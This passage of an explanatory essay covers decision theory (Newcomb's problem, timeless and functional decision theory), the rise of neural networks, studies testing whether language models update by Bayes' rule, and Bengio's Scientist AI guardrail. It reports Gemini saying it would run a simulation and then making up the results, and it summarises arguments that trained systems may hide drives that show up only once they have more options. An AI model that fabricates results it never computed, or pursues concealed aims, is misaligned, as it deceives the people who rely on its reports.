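If 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers have the gene, about 85% of chewers die, compared with 15% of non-chewers. Taking up gum is strong evidence that a person has the harmful gene, yet everyone should chew. Pearl's "do" calculation gets this right, because deleting the arrow from the gene to chewing leaves the probability of the gene unchanged. But treating the player's choice in Newcomb's problem the same way also leaves the money in box B unchanged, which implies that the player should take both boxes.

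Yudkowsky wanted a graph that recommends both chewing gum and taking one box. He first considered two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. Someone has inspected every transistor in both and knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but hasn't worked out which. She gives each screen a 50% chance of showing 669,186. In an ordinary causal graph, the two screens should be independent once she knows the full physical state of both calculators, so she should give a 25% chance to both showing 669,186. This is wrong because the screens will show the same number. Yudkowsky fixed this by adding a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen.

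He then treats a decision the same way. Andy is a person running on a computer, and the Predictor makes its prediction by running an exact copy of him. The graph contains these links:

- Andy's state at 7 a.m. influences both his choice at 8 a.m. and the copy's choice;
- the result of Andy's decision process, which Yudkowsky calls "AndyPlatonic", also influences both choices;
- the copy's choice determines what the Predictor puts in box B.

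A causal decision theorist performs the surgery on Andy's choice at 8 a.m., which amounts to imagining that the same calculation gives one answer in Andy and another in his copy. A timeless decision theorist performs it on AndyPlatonic instead. If that node is set to "only B", the copy takes only B, the box is full, and Andy gets $1 million. If it is set to "both", he gets $1,000. In the gum case, changing the result of one's deliberation doesn't change one's genes, so timeless decision theory still recommends gum. It also recommends that two copies of one program cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

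*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains why the theory needs surgery, using the example of an agent that knows it always picks the best option. If one option is worth 7 and another 6, the agent can reason that if it picked the second, the second would have to be worth at least 7. This follows from what the agent knows about itself, but it is false because the second option is worth 6. Surgery blocks the inference by cutting the chosen node off from its causes.

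The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* criticises the theory's successor, which Yudkowsky developed with Soares. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the player can see the money in both boxes. Schwarz holds that she should take both, because this guarantees her an extra $1,000. He accepts that most people who take only one end up millionaires, but considers their choice irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a way of deciding should be judged by how well it serves the people who use it. The two sides agree about who gets rich but disagree about whether rationality belongs to a single act or to the policy behind it.

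Yudkowsky acknowledged that the Bayesian networks he used are "not obviously suited" to uncertainty about related mathematical facts. If the Predictor only approximated Andy, he still drew an arrow from Andy's decision process to the prediction, for reasons he called somewhat ad hoc. Soares and Fallenstein asked whether two programs count as the same computation if they are written in different languages or agree only 98% of the time. They also thought Pearl's ordinary causal reasoning was probably good enough for building a superintelligent machine.

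### What replaced the blueprint

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and his students at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual competition to recognise what is in a photograph. It won by more than ten percentage points, according to Hao. In the summer of 2009, Hinton and two graduate students had already taken just a few months to match a speech recogniser that Microsoft had spent over a decade developing, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM. After 2012 neural networks quickly took over vision, speech and then language.

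A neural network consists of layers of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly makes small changes to them to reduce the network's errors. Nobody supplies a table for the alarm or an arrow from Earthquake to Alarm. If the network has learned that earthquakes set off alarms, that information is spread over many weights, and finding it is a research problem.

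Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, do use explicit probabilities. For any text, the model gives a probability to every possible next fragment, usually a word or part of one. Developers first train it by scoring it on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, which is the scoring rule from Yudkowsky's 2005 essay, applied trillions of times. But these probabilities are for pieces of text. A network that writes "there has probably been a burglary" has no entry for Burglary with a probability attached, and the probability it states may change if someone rephrases the question.

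Utility also became less explicit. Developers often go on to train a language model with rewards, such as for giving answers that people prefer or writing programs that pass a test. The reward changes the weights during training, but it isn't written anywhere in the finished model, and any aims the model has may differ from it. Game-playing programs stayed closer to the textbook design. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and searched ahead for moves likely to win. Its designers could write down its goal because the rules of Go define winning.

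So the Bayesian blueprint did not describe the leading systems. Pearl regretted this and dismissed the new methods as "just fitting a curve to data". He thought no amount of curve fitting would supply knowledge of causes.

### Who was surprised?

The success of neural networks surprised most of mainstream AI. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, told Hao that if anyone in 2011 had predicted front-page coverage within a few years, he and his colleagues would have thought they were "smoking something really strong". His remark was about fame, which is a little different from technical success, but researchers who expected the technical success would have been less surprised by the fame.

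*What has surprised me in computer technology*, an essay on a New York University site, describes how its writer would have reacted thirty or forty years earlier to the language and image programs of 2022. The programs, strange failures included, would have impressed him without convincing him that human-level AI was close. He would have been more surprised by how they were built, since they started with almost no built-in knowledge and learned from vast quantities of data. This is one person's memory, but it fits the ten pages that Russell and Norvig gave neural networks in 2010. Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had expected more of neural networks and had worked on them for decades outside the main centres of AI.

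Yudkowsky shared the general view and expressed it more scornfully than most. In a 2008 blog post, *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, he mocked the habit of presenting neural networks as the fresh alternative to logic. He worried chiefly that people would not understand a machine built from neural networks well enough to trust it with great power, though he didn't claim that the method could never work. He mainly misjudged how soon and how far it would advance. In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he admitted that GPT-4 was smarter than he had thought the technology would become.

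In 2016 MIRI published a second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, on the problems that would arise if AGI resembled the learning systems of that time. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) starts from neural networks. It says that engineers grow modern AIs rather than craft them, and that nobody can read a system's aims from its weights. Training rewards behaviour, so a system may acquire drives that produce the rewarded behaviour in training but different behaviour once it has more options. The book again compares training to evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener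 that provides no energy.

It would be partly fair to say that Yudkowsky kept the conclusion and replaced the argument. The 2001 design, in which programmers type statements to an AI that updates on them by Bayes' rule, has no counterpart in the book. But the smiley-face example of 2004 was already about a trained system whose aims nobody had chosen, so he didn't invent the newer argument after the older one failed. The book's argument depends on machines that pursue goals with great skill. A Bayesian design would produce such machines, but other designs might too.

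### Testing language models against Bayes' rule

Neural networks could still behave in a Bayesian way. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and the results depend heavily on the test.

One test checks for the martingale property, which any Bayesian's predictions have when the order of the data doesn't matter. A Bayesian can't expect her predictions to drift in a known direction, because if she did, she should change them now. Suppose she starts with two imaginary coin tosses, one head and one tail, and then sees a real head. She gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. After another head she would say 3/4, and after a tail 1/2. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these average 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which is her current prediction. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts that Fabian Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violate this property,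 even on artificial data as simple as coin tosses. For such data, no choice of prior makes the model's predictions exactly Bayesian.

Other studies measure how closely the models follow Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update their probabilities on new evidence more consistently with the rule, as the Bayesian explanation would predict. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested models in games with hidden information and found that their updates were roughly Bayesian at first but became less so as the games went on. Its main measure is the correlation between a model's changes of belief and the correct ones. A model that always changed its beliefs by half the correct amount would have a perfect correlation, so the paper also tracks the slope, which worsened as well.

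A test of agreement with Bayes' rule can also be too easy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude questions from psychology studies of people, and found that the models' conclusions roughly matched what their own stated priors and likelihoods implied. But in one of the studies, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, because the model had given the evidence zero probability if the hypothesis was false. Bayes' rule then requires certainty whatever the prior, so a model that always answers "certain" will pass without weighing anything. Claude also always gave the lowest possible fairness rating to a person who had made a Bayesian judgement of this sort about someone else.

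In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models acted as decision makers who heard from a prosecution or a defence. The larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian answers, and telling them to follow Bayes' rule didn't remove the errors. When the prompt supplied a formula for non-Bayesian updating, such as one that favours welcome conclusions, the larger models followed that accurately too. Because they can adopt several updating rules on request, it is hard to describe them as built around one.

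### Reasoning and code

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) is the most recent experiment and the most informative. It first tried to make Dutch books against three models, using questions about future events. For example, a forecaster who thinks a film is more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90% can be made to lose money for certain. When the models answered related questions in separate conversations, more than half the answers were exploitable for nearly every model and rule of probability. When they answered the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was exploitable in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. The models could follow the rules of probability when their earlier answers were in the same conversation, but they had no set of beliefs that carried over from one conversation to the next.

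In the second test, models classified proteins in five imaginary worlds. Each world had eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, all with made-up names so that no model could have seen them in training. The model received the prior and the exact probabilities of every measurement. It then chose experiments one at a time and gave a probability for every class after each one. Each class was the right answer once in each world, which made 40 runs per model.

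Filbry and colleagues measured the error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p is the correct posterior and q is the model's, then:

KL = sum, over all classes, of p × log(p ÷ q)

This divergence is how much worse the model scores, on average, than an exact Bayesian under the logarithmic rule. If a forecaster should say 70% for rain but says 90%, the divergence is 0.22, the difference between the scores of −0.88 and −1.10 in the earlier weather example.

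When five models had to answer without reasoning in writing first, the probability they gave the true class after the last experiment was at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability, and the older ones did no better than guessing. When three of the models could reason in writing first, their divergence fell almost to zero, and one, Gemma 4 31B, matched the Bayesian program throughout. The three models wrote down the likelihoods, applied Bayes' rule, and then often wrote thousands of words checking an answer that was already correct. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

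In a harder version, no formula gave the posteriors exactly. Gemini identified this without a hint and wrote that it would run a simulation, but it had no way to run one, so it made up the results. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

The models had every probability in advance, so the protein test is more like a probability exam than research. In a second game, the model had to guess an animal from yes-or-no answers. This was closer to ordinary thinking, but the correct answers came from the model's own estimates of how well each animal fits each reply. Reasoning helped here too, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions.

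Filbry and colleagues use Bayes as the standard for judging models, as Kahneman and Tversky did with their volunteers. Their results give less support to Bayes as an explanation of how the models work. The models that answered at once are fluent and know a great deal, yet they updated poorly on problems a student could solve. A defender can say that their fluency reflects Bayesian structure in predicting text, which training rewards directly, and that nobody should expect this structure to extend to an unfamiliar puzzle about proteins. This is reasonable, but it means that a mind can be Bayesian at one task and not at another.

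The neural network had no explicit posterior until it wrote one down, and then it behaved much like the textbook Bayesian agent while the calculation lasted. Filbry and colleagues suggest that future AI scientists should keep a written record of their beliefs, so that those beliefs stay consistent between conversations and people can inspect them. Explicit probabilities may therefore return as a document the machine maintains, rather than as the mechanism it runs on.

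### Must a capable agent contain a model of the world?

A theorem from 2025 supports part of the Bayesian explanation. In *General Agents Contain World Models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that an observer can work out the probabilities of the outcomes of a sufficiently capable agent's actions just from the choices it makes when given different goals.

The factory machine from the section on planning illustrates the method. A good machine has a 20% chance of wearing out each day that it runs. Suppose an agent must commit to either the goal that the machine wears out on at most *k* of 100 such days or the goal that it wears out on more than *k*. An agent that wants to succeed will choose the second goal when *k* is small and the first when *k* is large, and a capable one will switch at about *k* = 20. An observer who sees where the agent switches learns that it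 treats the daily risk as about 20%, even if that number appears nowhere in its program. The estimate becomes more accurate as the goals cover more days and the agent makes fewer mistakes.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent can see the complete state of the world, there are finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. The theorem also assumes that the agent's chance of success is close to the best possible for every goal in a large family, including long sequences of subgoals. The result doesn't hold for agents that consider only the next step. A machine that handled almost any long task would therefore need a model of the world, though Rodney Brooks's vacuum cleaners could do without one.

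The theorem identifies which information must be in the agent and how to extract it, which is much more than the claim that a successful mind has taken in evidence. But it assumes an agent that sees everything. Such an agent has no hidden facts to infer, so the theorem gives no reason to think that it updates by Bayes' rule. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has its own utility function, since someone else supplies the goals. And the model "in" the agent may exist only in the sense that Ramsey's and Savage's probabilities exist in people's choices. Language models also don't meet the theorem's strict conditions, because they see only a small part of the world and fail at many long tasks.

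### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who did as much as almost anyone to make neural networks succeed, has since proposed returning to an explicitly Bayesian design to make AI safer. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals.

The system has two parts. One proposes theories that might explain the data D and gives each a posterior probability, with a prior that favours short theories, as Solomonoff's did. The other answers questions by averaging over the theories:

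P(answer | question, D) = sum, over all theories T, of P(T | D) × P(answer | question, T)

Suppose two theories disagree about whether a new drug is dangerous. One has a posterior probability of 90% and gives a 1% chance of serious harm, and the other has a posterior of 10% and gives a 60% chance. A system that used only the more probable theory would answer 1%. Weighting both theories by their posteriors gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 6.9%, which is high enough that a cautious doctor wouldn't prescribe the drug. Bengio and colleagues want to use the same calculation as a guardrail around other AIs, by blocking any action whose probability of serious harm is above a threshold.

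Nobody can list all the theories, so the plan is to train neural networks on a problem whose one best solution is the Bayesian posterior, with more computing power bringing them closer to it. Earlier blueprints were stopped by the objection that exact calculation is impossible, which this plan avoids by accepting an approximation. But the approximation may again be poor where accuracy matters, as simulation methods were for very rare events. The guardrail depends on small probabilities of disaster, and a network could get most questions right and still be badly wrong about those.

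The design keeps the part of the textbook agent that forms beliefs and removes the part that acts on them. Bengio and colleagues agree with the early safety writers that the utility function is the source of danger. A critic could reply that people will want machines that act, and will connect a good predictor to a system that can. The proposal partly addresses this objection by offering the guardrail for such machines.

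In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in initial funding, to develop the idea. The 2025 paper set out a research plan rather than a working system, and the plan depends on the unproven assumption that a neural network can learn to approximate Bayesian inference well enough.
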